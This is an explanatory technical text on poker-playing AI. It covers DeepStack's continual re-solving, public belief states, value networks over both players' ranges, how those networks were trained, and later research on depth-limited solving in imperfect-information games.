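*Monte Carlo Continual Resolving for Online Strategy Computation in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Kovařík and Lisý, 2018) compares ways of averaging the values, using a solver that estimates them from random samples of play. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with a single equilibrium, plain averages eventually drifted away from the correct values, while averages that gave more weight to rounds in which the players were more likely to reach the situation converged to them. DeepStack doesn't sample, so it may not have the same problem. In small versions of poker and Liar's Dice, the values settled long before the strategy stopped being exploitable, so a solve can pass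 on good limits even if its strategy is still rough.

A poker program can easily discard each strategy after using it, because every action is public, so the program never faces the same public state twice in one game. In some other games, a player may move several times before the public state changes, and the general version of the algorithm by Šustr and colleagues has to keep its strategy until then. DeepStack does save every pre-flop solve between games, and reuses it when the same betting sequence comes up again.

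### The opponent's range

Under the three rules, the program doesn't track the opponent's range, which unsafe solving depends on. It doesn't need to, because in the third step of the solve the opponent enters the subgame only with hands that are worth more inside it than their limits. This lets the program build a suitable range from the limits alone.

Building a range from nothing takes many rounds, though. DeepStack therefore uses an estimate of the opponent's range for its first action in each betting round, when the subgame is largest. The estimate comes from its last solve in the previous round, and DeepStack uses it in two ways:

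- If the opponent has already acted in the new round, the gadget game deals the opponent's hand from a mixture of 90% estimate and 10% uniform distribution. The opponent can still take the stored value with any hand. The guarantee survives because every hand keeps some probability.
- If DeepStack acts first, then 90% of the time a hand drawn from the estimate has to enter the subgame, with no choice. This is close to unsafe solving, and it gives up the guarantee if the estimate is wrong.

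Burch (2017), in *Time and Space*, tested forced entry on a flawed blueprint for Leduc hold'em, using the blueprint's own range as the estimate. Forcing the opponent into the subgame with any probability from 1% to 90% gave a less exploitable strategy than either plain re-solving or unsafe solving, which forces the opponent in every time. The gain over plain re-solving comes from hands that would otherwise stay out of the subgame, a problem that Kubíček and colleagues later addressed. Burch suggests that forced entry does little harm as long as the opponent is free to choose often enough to make up for a bad estimate. DeepStack's 90% is at the upper end of the probabilities that worked in every version of his test, and Leduc hold'em is a very small game.

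### Bets of an unexpected size

The program also does not change its limits when the opponent bets an amount the program did not consider. The three invented hands from earlier show why. The table lists what each reply to the program's bet is worth to the opponent.

| Opposing hand | Fold | Call | Raise | Stored limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | −50 | +100 | +120 | +120 |
| Medium | −50 | −30 | −45 | −30 |
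| Weak | −50 | −90 | −70 | −50 |

The stored limit is the value of the best reply. Suppose the opponent raises by an unusual amount. The program sets up a new subgame with the actual pot and amount to call, and keeps the same three limits. Its new strategy has to hold the strong hand to at most 120 after this raise, the medium hand to −30 and the weak hand to −50. If it does, the raise is worth no more to any hand than the best reply that hand already had, so even an opponent who knew exactly how the program would respond would gain nothing by choosing that amount. The same reasoning covers every possible amount, so the program never needs to round a bet and never misjudges the pot as Claudico did.

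Only the opponent's bet can fall outside the last solve. Schmid points out that the solve includes every possible next public card and every bet the program might make.

Burch shows that other limits would also preserve the guarantee. Ordinary re-solving would use the value of the raise, which is +120, −45 and −70 for the three hands. Another option is the value of the best reply other than the raise, which is +100, −30 and −50. But the program would then need to store separate values for different replies, and ordinary re-solving would need a value for a raise that the program had never considered. DeepStack's limit needs only one number per hand, whatever the opponent does. The drawback is that the program may gain nothing from some of the opponent's mistakes. An opponent who wrongly raises with the medium hand would get −45 against the old strategy but may get −30 against the new one.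 Against an opponent who plays optimally, the new strategy does no worse than the old one.

All of this assumes that the stored value is the best the opponent can do. DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes in each solve, and if one that it leaves out would earn the opponent more, the limit is too low. Burch regards the limits as safe if those few sizes give a good estimate of each hand's value. Schmid cautions that the values could be considerably different.

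### How high and how low a limit can be

According to Moravčík and colleagues, each limit must be at least as high as what the opponent can achieve with that hand in the current public state, and no higher than the most the hand could have earned through any choice on the way there. In the table, the strong hand's limit must be 120, because both bounds are 120. The medium hand's limit can be anything from −45 to −30.

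Coin Toss shows what goes wrong when either condition is broken. In equilibrium, playing and selling are each worth 0.50 to Player One with heads and −0.50 with tails, so these are the only valid limits.

Suppose Player Two instead stores 0.40 for heads, which is too low. No strategy can hold heads to 0.40 and tails to −0.50 at once, because the values of playing heads and playing tails always add up to zero. In the gadget game, guessing heads anywhere from 25% to 30% of the time is now equally good. If Player Two chooses 30%, playing a tail is worth −0.40, so Player One can sell every head and play every tail for an average of 5 cents.

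If Player Two stores 0.60, which is too high, any frequency from 20% to 25% stays within the limits. At 20%, playing a head is worth 0.60, so Player One can play every head, sell every tail, and again average 5 cents. Because each side of the coin comes up half the time, a 10-cent mistake in either direction can cost Player Two 5 cents per game.

### The cost of solving to the end

Continual re-solving needs very little memory and spends no time on parts of the game that the players can no longer reach. Šustr and colleagues contrast it with Online Outcome Sampling, an earlier sound method that simulates play from the beginning of the game at every decision. That method keeps sampling actions that can no longer happen, and its memory use grows as the game goes on.

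But each solve has to run to the end of the game. This is manageable on the river. Before the flop it means solving almost all of HUNL, and the starting limits require solving the entire game. Moravčík and colleagues therefore call the method impractical by itself, and Schmid tested the full version only on small games.

Burch notes that a modern machine has enough memory to run CFR-D on HUNL if the algorithm repeatedly splits the game into smaller parts, but that one iteration would take longer than a human lifetime. To play HUNL, a program therefore has to stop each solve long before the end of the game and get the remaining values some other way.

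## What is a public belief state, and what is its value?

A chess program that cannot search to the end of the game stops after some number of moves and estimates the value of each position it reaches. A poker program that stops its solves early needs a similar estimate. Poker's closest equivalent to a chess position is the public state, but a public state has no value of its own.

### A bet in Kuhn poker

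Kuhn poker is small enough to solve by hand. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip into the pot and receives one card. Player One can check or bet one chip. If Player One bets, Player Two can fold or call. If Player One checks, Player Two can check, which leads to a showdown, or bet one chip, and Player One then folds or calls. The higher card wins at showdown. Garrido-Merchán (2026) works through the whole game in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* and finds that it is worth −1/18 of a chip to Player One.

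Suppose Player One has bet and Player Two holds the queen. Folding loses one chip. Calling wins two chips against a jack and loses two against a king. Player One gains nothing by betting with a queen, because Player Two would fold a jack and call with a king, so Player One bets only with a jack or a king.

If Player One bets every king and a third of the jacks, a bet comes from a jack 25% of the time and from a king 75% of the time. Calling is then worth 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 2 = −1, the same as folding. If Player One instead bets every jack and every king, the two cards are equally likely, so calling is worth 0, which is better than folding. The table also includes the case in which Player One never bluffs. In the last column, Player Two responds as well as possible with every card, which means always folding a jack and always calling with a king.

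| Jacks that Player One bets | Chance of a jack after a bet | Queen calls | Queen folds | Value of the bet to Player One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | −2 | −1 | +1.000 |
| One in three | 25% | −1 | −1 | +0.625 |
| All | 50% | 0 | −1 | −0.250 |

In every row, Player One has bet and the pot holds three chips, so the public state is the same. The value of that state depends on which cards Player One would have bet with, and that can't be determined from the cards on the table or the betting.

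### Adding the ranges

Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, call the missing object, which consists of the public state and both players' ranges, a public belief state. In the middle row of the table, the public belief state after the bet consists of the bet, a range of 1/4, 0 and 3/4 for Player One's jack, queen and king, and a range of 1/3 for each card for Player Two, who has not acted yet.

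Each range reflects only how its own player has acted. The rule that two players cannot hold the same card comes in when chance deals from the ranges. If r₁(x) is the probability of hand x in Player One's range and r₂(y) that of hand y in Player Two's, the probability of the deal (x, y) is proportional to

r₁(x) × r₂(y)

if the hands share no card, and zero otherwise. A Player Two who holds the king therefore knows that the bet came from a jack, although Player One's range consists mostly of kings.

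In HUNL, each range has 1,326 entries, so the two together have 2,652. There are 1,326 × 1,225 = 1,624,350 ways to deal two hands, more than 600 times as many. Schmid explains that the ranges are enough because players choose their actions knowing only their own hand, so the probability of any deal splits into one factor for each player and one for the cards. The public part adds few numbers because a program can ignore most of the betting history and keep just the public cards, the size of the pot relative to the stacks and a few details such as whose turn it is. The neural network that Brown and colleagues trained for HUNL takes 2,660 numbers as input, and all but eight are range entries.

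The ranges follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule, so they are defined only once both strategies are fixed. Brown and colleagues assume that the strategies are common knowledge, meaning that both players know them, both know that the other knows them, and so on. They illustrate the assumption with a second version of a card game, in which a referee sees the players' cards but the players do not. On each turn, a player announces how often they would take each action with each possible card. The referee then picks an action at random, using the probabilities announced for the player's actual card.

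In the referee's version of Kuhn poker, Player One might announce "always bet a king, bet a jack one time in three, never bet a queen". If the referee then bets, both players can work out that Player One's range is now 1/4 jack, 0 queen and 3/4 king. Neither player knows anything that the other does not, so this is a game without hidden information, like chess, but its positions are public belief states. Brown and colleagues' example has a deck of 52 cards, one card for each player and a choice between folding, calling and raising. A position in that game includes 104 probabilities, 52 for each player, and a single move consists of 156, one for each combination of card and action. The referee's game is strategically identical to the original because a player who knows the opponent's strategy learns nothing from the announcement.

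Real opponents do not announce their strategies, but Brown and colleagues defend the assumption that strategies are known. They note that it is common in game theory, and that in repeated play an adversary would eventually work out how a player plays. The assumption matters less during a solve, because both strategies are the program's own and it can calculate the ranges they produce after any sequence of actions. The program cannot know the real opponent's range at the start of the solve, so DeepStack's gadget game builds a substitute from the opponent's limits.

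### One value for the state and one for each hand

Let β be a public belief state, and suppose both players follow an equilibrium from there on. The value of β to Player One is the average over all deals,

V₁(β) = Σ p(x, y | β) × v₁(x, y),

where p(x, y | β) is the probability of the deal and v₁(x, y) is what Player One wins from it on average. Player Two's value is −V₁(β).

The value of a public belief state is unique. Schmid shows that a public belief state is the start of a complete game, in which chance first deals the hands from the two ranges and play then continues under the normal rules. This game is two-player and zero-sum, so all its equilibria have the same value.

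At the start of Kuhn poker, both ranges are uniform and the value to Player One is −1/18. In one equilibrium, Player One bets every king and a third of the jacks, which amounts to 4 games out of 9. The value after a bet is 0.625. In the other 5 games, Player One checks, which leaves a range of 40% jacks and 60% queens and a value of −0.6. The average is 4/9 × 0.625 + 5/9 × (−0.6) = −1/18. As in chess, the value of a state can therefore be calculated from the values of the states that follow it.

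CFR needs more detail than this, because it updates the strategy for each hand separately. The counterfactual value of hand x is the most that Player One can win with it on average while Player Two keeps to an equilibrium strategy:

v₁(x | β) = max Σ p(y | x, β) × v₁(x, y).

The formula sums over Player Two's hands and takes the maximum over everything Player One might do from β on. Player One's range affects the result only through Player Two's strategy, so even a hand that Player One would never hold at β has a value. Papers on CFR often include the algorithm's probability weighting in this number, which does not change which action is best.

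A value function for poker therefore returns a vector, with one number for each hand of each player. The value of the state to a player is the average of that player's hand values, weighted by the probability of each hand. But the hand values need not be unique. With 25% jacks in Player One's range, Player Two's queen can call with any frequency c. Player One's jack then faces a king half the time and loses two chips. The other half of the time it faces a queen, and it loses two chips if the queen calls and wins one if the queen folds. The jack's value is −0.5 − 1.5c, and the same calculation gives 1 + 0.5c for the king.

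| How often the queen calls | Value of the jack | Value of the king | Value of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −0.50 | 1.00 | 0.625 |
| One time in three | −1.00 | 1.17 | 0.625 |
| Always | −2.00 | 1.50 | 0.625 |

Every row is an equilibrium of the game that starts at this public belief state, but only the middle row belongs to an equilibrium of the whole of Kuhn poker. Checking with a jack is worth −1 to Player One. If Player Two never called with the queen, bluffing would be worth −0.50, so Player One would bluff with every jack. If Player Two always called with the queen, Player One would never bluff, and Player Two should then fold the queen. Solving from the right ranges finds the right value for the state but may return any of these calling frequencies. The limits in a gadget game remove the ambiguity here, because Player Two must call with the queen at least a third of the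 time to hold Player One's jack to −1, and at most a third of the time to hold the king to 1.17.

### How the two kinds of value are related

The value of the state is connected geometrically to the values of the hands. Let p be the share of jacks in Player One's range after a bet, the rest being kings. If Player Two always folds a queen, the state is worth 1 − 1.5p to Player One. If Player Two always calls with a queen, it is worth 1.5 − 3.5p. Player Two chooses whichever is lower, so the graph of the state's value against p is two line segments that meet at p = 1/4.

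The ends of these lines give the hand values. At p = 1, Player One always has a jack, and the line for a folding queen has a height of −0.50, the jack's value in the first row of the table. At p = 0, Player One always has a king, and the line's height is 1, the king's value. The line for a calling queen has a height of −2 at p = 1 and 1.50 at p = 0, as in the last row.

Brown and colleagues proved that this holds in every two-player zero-sum game:

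v₁(x | β) = V₁(β) + g · eₓ.

Here eₓ is the vector with a 1 for hand x and 0 for every other hand, and g is a supergradient of V₁ with respect to Player One's range. A supergradient is the slope of a line, or of a flat surface when there are more than two hands, that touches a concave function at one point and never runs below it. (To take slopes in every direction, the proof extends V₁ to ranges whose probabilities do not add up to 1.) The entry of g for a hand is how much better or worse that hand does than the average of the range. In the middle row of the last table, the entries are −1.63 for the jack and +0.54 for the king.

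The proof has three steps:

1. Hold Player Two's strategy fixed. Player One's best play with a hand does not depend on how likely the other hands are, so each hand has a fixed value. The value of the state is an average of these, weighted by Player One's range, and its graph is a straight line.
2. Player Two can choose among many strategies and picks the one that gives Player One the least. The value of the state therefore follows the lowest of many lines, which makes it a concave function.
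3. An equilibrium strategy for Player Two is one whose line touches this function at the current range. The slope of that line consists of the hand values, measured from the value of the state.

Player One's hand values are unique where only one line touches, but where several lines meet, as at p = 1/4, each line gives a different, equally valid set of values.

The theorem explains why hand values are useful to a solver. They show how the value of the state would change if a player's range contained slightly more of one hand and slightly less of the others. CFR can use this information to improve a strategy in many small steps. In theory, a function returning only the single number V₁(β) would also be enough, because its slopes contain the hand values. Brown and colleagues see no immediate practical use for this but suggest that it could help in games where each player might be in any of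 billions of private situations. Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues (2019), in *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, consider the result hard to use and note that even its discoverers trained their network to predict hand values.

Hand values are harder to estimate than state values because they can jump where the lines meet. If the share of jacks rises from 24% to 26%, the value of the state falls only from 0.64 to 0.59, but the value of the jack drops from −0.50 to −2. Schmid found the same behaviour in rock-paper-scissors and points out that such jumps occur only at these meeting points. Equilibrium play tends to lead to them, because a player who mixes two actions must be indifferent between them.

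### Which value functions a solver can use

A solver that stops early works out strategies only for the part of the game before the stopping point, called the trunk, and takes the values at the trunk's end from a value function. Brown and colleagues use a variant of rock-paper-scissors to show that giving each state a single fixed value, as in chess, is not enough. Wins count double if either player chose scissors, and the equilibrium strategy is 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors. Suppose the trunk ends as soon as Player One has made a hidden choice. Against an opponent playing the equilibrium strategy, rock, paper and scissors are all worth zero, so these fixed values give the solver no basis for choosing one strategy over another.

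A value function that takes the range as input does not have this problem. If the solver starts by playing each action a third of the time, Player Two's best reply is rock. Against rock, Player One's rock is worth 0, paper +1 and scissors −2. Regret matching then shifts towards paper, which changes the range, so the function returns new values for the next iteration.

Kovařík and colleagues asked which value functions make this procedure work. They distinguish three kinds, based on which hands have the right values at the end of the trunk.

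| Kind of value function | Hands with correct values | Enough for |
|---|---|---|
| Reachably optimal | Those that the current strategies actually bring there | The value of the state |
| Counterfactually optimal | Also those that a player could have brought there against the opponent's current strategy | CFR |
| Universally optimal | All, including those that need both players to depart from their strategies | CFR, and ordinary chess-like search in games without hidden information |

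Fixing the ranges and finding any equilibrium of the rest of the game gives a reachably optimal function. Kovařík and colleagues proved that, with such a function, the solutions of the shortened game are exactly the trunk strategies that belong to equilibria of the full game. But they also constructed a game in which CFR does not find such a solution, though they had at first expected a reachably optimal function to be sufficient.

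Two players each choose heads or tails. Player One wins a point if the choices match and loses a point if they differ, with a tiny bonus for two heads. Player One can then either do nothing or give the opponent 1,000 points. Player One should never give the points away, but a reachably optimal function may return the value of doing so in situations that Player One's current strategy never reaches, because those values do not affect the average. CFR begins with both players choosing at random, and all the values are correct. Because of the bonus, Player One then starts always choosing heads, and Player Two responds by always choosing tails. Player One now loses every game but never switches to tails, because the function gives switching a value of −999. The average strategy approaches "always heads", which is highly exploitable.

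Counterfactually optimal functions prevent this because they also return correct values for choices that a player currently avoids. Kovařík and colleagues proved that, with such a function, the exploitability of the trunk strategy falls to zero as CFR continues. In their proof, they treat the procedure as a case of CFR-D, which has the same requirement. Solvers that ignore hands a player never brings to that point in the game can meet this requirement by switching to a best response for those hands. CFR doesn't need this correction as long as the solver keeps the two players' ranges separate.

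Kovařík and colleagues proved that the two players' ranges at a public state are enough to compute counterfactually optimal values there, regardless of how the players arrived at those ranges or what they do in other public states. A value function therefore does not need the whole trunk strategy as input, and a solver can treat each public state at the end of the trunk as a separate problem.

They also proved that no shorter description works in general, although a particular game may allow one. For any trunk, the game can be continued so that removing a single deal from a public state changes the value of another deal in that state.

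Because optimal values are not unique, a neural network's training examples may come from different optimal value functions, and the network is then likely to learn something close to their average. In Kuhn poker this would be harmless. The average of the first and last rows of the hand-value table is −1.25 for the jack and 1.25 for the king, which are the correct values if a player holding the queen calls half the time. Brown and colleagues observe that an average of supergradients is itself a supergradient. Kovařík and colleagues also want the averaged values to match some actual way of playing the rest of the game. They leave open whether this holds for counterfactually optimal value functions, but they had no trouble with this in their experiments.

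### From teams to opponents

The idea behind public belief states comes from the study of teams whose members share a goal but not all of their information. In Garrido-Merchán's example, a victim is behind one of two doors, and two rescuers must each choose a door without talking to each other. Each rescuer receives a private signal that is correct 80% of the time. They score 10 if both choose the right door, −10 if both choose the wrong one and −2 if they choose different doors.

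Neither rescuer can calculate the best choice from their own signal alone, because the result also depends on what the other will do. But they can agree on their rules in advance. A rule specifies which door to choose after each signal, so there are four possible rules per rescuer and sixteen pairs. In the best pair, both rescuers follow their signals, which earns 5.36 points on average. If splitting up loses 20 points instead of 2, they do better to ignore the signals and always choose the same door.

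In 2013, Ashutosh Nayyar, Aditya Mahajan and Demosthenis Teneketzis turned this into a general method. They imagine a coordinator who knows only what all the team members know and who gives each member a rule for turning private information into an action. Because the coordinator is the only decision-maker, standard planning methods apply. The coordinator needs to track a probability distribution over the state of the world and everyone's private information, given what is common knowledge. Frans Oliehoek, in 2013, and Jilles Dibangoye and colleagues, in 2016, developed similar descriptions for teams that plan together and then act separately.

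In 2017, DeepStack's developers used the same kind of object as the input to their value network, but they described it in terms of public states and ranges. Brown and colleagues introduced the name "public belief state" in 2020. They credited the work on teams with the concept and DeepStack with the earlier use of a value function defined on such states.

Garrido-Merchán's 2026 monograph classifies many claimed equivalences between games and single-agent decision problems as identities, exact reductions or analogies, and counts public belief states among the exact reductions. The player who announces a strategy to the referee has the same role as the team's coordinator, but here there are two coordinators with opposite goals. Common knowledge is also a less natural assumption here than in a team, whose members can agree on their rules beforehand.

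The reduction removes the hidden information but leaves an enormous number of possible moves. With A actions and H possible hands, there are Aᴴ rules that assign one action to each hand. Kuhn poker has 8 such rules, while HUNL with only two actions has 2¹³²⁶, or about 10³⁹⁹, even before allowing for mixed strategies. No program can try them one by one as a chess program tries moves. In two-player zero-sum games, the concave shape of the value function lets a solver start from any rule and use the hand values to adjust the probabilities for each hand separately.

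## How does DeepStack's value network replace the rest of the game?

DeepStack solves each subgame only to a limited depth, usually the end of the current betting round, and takes the values beyond that point from a neural network. Researchers call this depth-limited solving. The network approximates the value function over public belief states by estimating a value for every hand from both players' ranges.

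### Why the solver needs new values on every iteration

Kuhn poker shows how the values and the strategy depend on each other. Suppose the solver stops right after Player One's first action. For simplicity, assume Player One always bets a king and always checks a queen, so the solver only has to find how often Player One should bluff with a jack.

Checking a jack is worth −1, and betting it is also worth −1 in equilibrium. A solver that always used these values would therefore never change how often it bets the jack. If it started by betting half the time, Player Two could call with every queen, and Player One would lose 1/9 of a chip per game instead of 1/18.

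The table shows five iterations of regret matching with a value function that takes the current range as input each time. The values are exact, while a network would give estimates.

| Iteration | Jacks that Player One bets | Share of jacks among the bets | Value of betting a jack | Total regret for betting | Total regret for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 33% | −2.00 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
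| 2 | None | 0% | −0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | None | 0% | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 33% | −2.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | None | 0% | −0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A bet with a jack loses two chips if queens call and half a chip on average if they fold. After the fifth iteration, the regrets of 0.50 and 1.00 give a bluffing frequency of one third, the equilibrium frequency. The frequency keeps moving after that, but its average approaches one third. The value of the bet was not −1 in any of the five iterations. The solver finds the right frequency because the value changes with the range.

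### One iteration on the flop

When DeepStack acts on the flop, each iteration of its solve begins by passing both players' ranges down the tree. Where a call or a second check ends the betting, any of 49 turn cards may follow. For each card, DeepStack gives the network the pot size and the two ranges at that point, and the network returns values as fractions of the pot. DeepStack converts these values into chips, combines them across the cards and passes the results back up the tree to update the regrets and strategies.

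A chess program evaluates a position once, but DeepStack has to evaluate each of these public states 1,000 times on the flop because each new strategy changes the ranges. A graphics card makes this fast by evaluating many states in one batch.

### Inside the network

DeepStack has one network for the start of the flop and one for the start of the turn. Each takes 2,001 numbers as input. One is the pot as a fraction of the players' stacks, and the other 2,000 describe the two players' ranges. DeepStack sorts the 1,326 possible hands into 1,000 clusters and enters each player's total probability for each cluster.

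Hopner and Loza Mencía (2018) describe this kind of clustering in *Analysis and Optimization of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks*. For each hand, a computer calculates the chance of beating a random opposing hand for each way the remaining cards could come, then groups hands whose chances have a similar distribution. A hand that is mediocre whatever comes and a hand that will end up either very strong or worthless may have the same average chance of winning, but they belong in different clusters. Since the clusters depend on the public cards, the network needs no separate input for these cards.

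The network's inputs pass through seven layers of 500 units each, with about 3.5 million adjustable weights in total. The network returns a value for each cluster and player, and DeepStack gives every hand in a cluster that cluster's value.

In poker, one player's gain is the other's loss, but these layers don't guarantee that the two players' average values sum to zero. An outer step corrects this. It averages each player's values, weighted by the input ranges, adds the two averages and subtracts half of the sum from every value. The example uses three clusters per player and invented values in fractions of the pot.

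| | Range | Values before | Average before | Values after | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player One | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | +0.40, −0.10, −0.50 | +0.07 | +0.38, −0.12, −0.52 | +0.05 |
| Player Two | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | −0.20, +0.10, +0.60 | −0.03 | −0.22, +0.08, +0.58 | −0.05 |

The averages before the correction add up to 0.04, so the outer step subtracts 0.02 from all six values. The network also applies this correction during training, so training adjusts the weights based on the corrected values.

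### Training on random situations

The network learned from solved examples, not from games between people. For the turn network, Moravčík and colleagues generated 10 million situations, each with random public cards, a random pot size and two random ranges. They chose the distribution of pot sizes to resemble that in games between earlier programs.

The ranges had to cover whatever CFR might produce in the middle of a solve, including ranges that no good player would have. The generator sorts the hands by strength, splits them into a weaker and a stronger half, and divides the total probability of 1 between the halves at random. It then repeats the procedure within each half until every hand has its own probability. With four hands, it might give 0.7 to the weaker two and 0.3 to the stronger two, then split the 0.7 into 0.1 and 0.6, and the 0.3 into 0.25 and 0.05.

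A computer solved each situation to the end of the game with 1,000 iterations of a CFR variant, allowing only folds, calls, pot-sized bets and all-in bets (bets of all remaining chips). Solving all 10 million situations took more than 175 years of processor time, or about nine minutes per situation, spread over 6,144 cores.

DeepStack's own depth-limited solver produced the flop network's training values, using the finished turn network at its depth limit, so any errors in the turn network also affect those values. Solving one million flop situations took half a year of graphics-card time, spread over 20 cards. An auxiliary network, for the end of the pre-flop round, learned the average of the flop network's values over all 22,100 possible flops.

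Training each network took about two days on one graphics card. Moravčík and colleagues kept the version that did best on validation data, which are situations left out of training. The table shows the average loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce.

| Network | Training situations | Loss on training data | Loss on validation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | 10 million | 0.016 | 0.026 |
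| Flop | 1 million | 0.008 | 0.034 |
| Auxiliary | 10 million | 0.000053 | 0.000055 |

The flop network had the fewest examples and fits them much better than it fits new situations, so more data would probably have helped.

Moravčík and colleagues state their Huber losses, 0.026 and 0.034, as fractions of the pot. In its standard form, the Huber loss is half the square of any error smaller than 1, so these losses correspond to typical errors of about 23% and 26% of the pot in a single value, not 2.6% and 3.4%. Hopner and Loza Mencía's figures fit this reading, with one Huber loss of 0.0258 next to a mean squared error of 0.0544, whose square root is 0.23. Part of the error may not be real, because hand values are not unique. The network may have learned the values of one equilibrium while the validation data contain those of another.

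### The lookahead tree

DeepStack's lookahead tree is the part of the game it solves before using the value network. The tree always includes folding, calling and going all-in, plus a few other bets. The table gives the sizes of those other bets as multiples of the pot.

| Round | Iterations | Left out of the average | DeepStack's next action | Opponent's reply | Later actions | Values beyond the tree |
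|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-flop | 1,000 | 980 | ½, 1 | ½, 1, 2 | 1 | Auxiliary network, then flop network |
| Flop | 1,000 | 500 | ½, 1 | 1 | 1 | Turn network |
| Turn | 1,000 | 500 | ½, 1 | 1 | 1 | None, solves to the end |
| River | 2,000 | 1,000 | ½, 1, 2 | ½, 1, 2 | 1 | None, solves to the end |

When DeepStack stops its search at the end of a betting round, no player is facing a bet, so the network doesn't need a bet size as an input. Before the flop, each iteration with the flop network requires evaluating 22,100 flops. DeepStack therefore uses the auxiliary network for the first 980 iterations and the flop network for the last 20, which are the only ones that count towards the average. On the turn, it solves the river as well, but treats all river hands in the same cluster alike. When it reaches the river, it solves again without clusters.

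At the start of the game, limiting the lookahead to four actions reduces the problem from 10¹⁶⁰ decision points to at most 10¹⁷. Allowing only a few bet sizes reduces it further, to about 10⁷, but the proof that DeepStack is sound does not cover this restriction. Moravčík and colleagues report that a single NVIDIA GeForce GTX 1080 graphics card solves such a tree in under five seconds. In the matches against professionals, DeepStack's median time per action was 5.9 seconds on the flop, 5.4 on the turn and 2.2 on the river. Its median over all actions was 2.3 seconds, compared with 9.6 for the humans, some of whom were playing several games at once.

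With newer hardware and solvers, evaluating the network need not be the slowest part of an iteration. *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Li and Huang, 2026) reports timings for the stages of an iteration on a desktop machine, using a tree with two million information sets. A flop iteration took about 54 milliseconds, which allows roughly 100 iterations in five seconds. The network took 11.5 milliseconds of this and ran on the graphics processor while the main processor did other work. Passing values back up the tree took 16.9 milliseconds, and calculating how likely the opponent was to reach each situation took 14.2.

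### How many bet sizes are enough?

Moravčík and colleagues tested how much accuracy they lost by using small trees. They solved each of 100 random river situations with different sets of bets, using 1,000 iterations per solution. They compared the results with a reference solution that used nine bet sizes and 4,000 iterations, and measured error as the absolute difference from the reference values in mbb/g.

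| Bets besides folding, calling and all-in | Size of the tree | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Eight sizes, from the minimum to 10 pots | 555,000 | 18.06 |
| ½, 1 and 2 pots | 360,000 | 20.96 |
| 1 and 2 pots | 204,000 | 27.69 |
| ½ and 1 pot | 126,000 | 41.42 |
| 1 pot | 61,000 | 25.51 |
| ½ pot | 100,000 | 58.24 |
| 2 pots | 48,000 | 64.79 |

A single pot-sized bet gives an error not far above that of the full set, with a tree one ninth of the size. Even the full set has an error of 18 because it ran for only 1,000 iterations. Adding a half-pot bet to the pot-sized one doubles the size of the tree and increases the error.

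This explains why DeepStack uses only pot-sized and all-in bets deep in its trees, where it needs only values. It considers more sizes for its own next action because it will choose from them. However, the test covers only the river, and its reference also leaves out most of the bets the rules allow.

### What later researchers found in these networks

DeepStack's network gives all hands in a cluster the same value, so if one hand is worth −1.0 and another −1.3, the best it can do is give both −1.15. Hopner and Loza Mencía measured the error this causes by replacing each hand's value with its cluster's average in 300,000 solved turn situations. Without any network predictions, the loss was 0.0258, about as large as DeepStack's whole validation loss on the turn.

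Hopner and Loza Mencía then trained one network on 1,000 clusters of hands and another on all 1,326 hand probabilities per player, with the public cards as separate inputs. On new situations, the cluster network had a loss of 0.0102 for the values of clusters but 0.0297 for the values of actual hands. The network without clusters had a loss of 0.0143 for actual hands, though it was trained on only about 3% as many situations as DeepStack's turn network. Hopner and Loza Mencía measured only prediction errors, so they did not show that a program using the better network would win more.

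Kovařík and colleagues measured the exploitability of strategies in three games. A solver with a value network produced strategies of low exploitability only if the network was close to optimal. Their networks learned from random situations, as DeepStack's did, and still worked well on the situations that came up during solving. The choice of loss function made little difference, which surprised them.

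Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues (2020), in *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks*, rebuilt DeepStack and played it against Slumbot, a strong program that looks up a precomputed strategy. Their networks had validation losses of 0.016 on the turn and 0.028 on the flop, lower than the originals, but the rebuilt program lost by 63 mbb/g over 150,000 games. The standard error was 40 mbb/g, so the loss could be due to luck. Unlike DeepStack, the rebuilt program used a river network on the turn, because Moravčík and colleagues had not published the details of their river clusters.

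Zarick and colleagues then built an improved program, Supremus, which beat Slumbot by 176 mbb/g with a standard error of 44. It kept the 1,000 clusters and the seven layers of 500 units but changed much else:

- **Training data:** 20 million turn situations and 5 million flop situations, plus 50 million for a new river network. The validation loss on the flop fell to 0.011, a third of DeepStack's.
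- **Solving:** a CFR variant that converges faster, running entirely on a graphics card. It completes 1,000 iterations on the flop in 0.8 seconds, more than six times as fast as DeepStack.
- **Bet sizes:** six for the program's next action, besides going all-in, where DeepStack usually has two.

The matches show that the general design could play much better than the rebuilt DeepStack did, but not how much each change contributed, because they compared complete programs.

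### Letting the opponent choose how to continue

*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) describes a way to stop early without giving ranges to a network. At the depth limit, the opponent chooses one of several complete strategies for the rest of the game, while the program is assumed to follow its blueprint. The game then ends with the payoff that these two strategies would produce on average. The paper calls the method multi-valued states because each state has one value for each of the opponent's strategies. As in the real game, the opponent must make the same choice in all states that look the same to them.

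The rock-paper-scissors variant in which scissors counts double shows how this works. Suppose the solver stops after Player One's hidden choice, and Player Two can continue with "always rock", "always paper" or "always scissors". The only strategy for Player One that does not lose to any of them is the equilibrium of 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors.

But the choice of continuations matters. If "always scissors" is missing, the solver's best strategy is 80% paper and 20% scissors. By the solver's calculation, this strategy wins 0.4 points per game on average, but it would lose 1.6 per game on average to a real opponent who plays scissors.

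Brown, Sandholm and Amos proved that the method finds an equilibrium strategy if the opponent can choose among all pure strategies (those without randomness) and the program's assumed play after the limit is itself part of an equilibrium. Kovařík and colleagues point out that one can rarely know that part of an equilibrium without already knowing the rest. They see the result as a guide to designing good heuristics, not a guarantee for a practical program.

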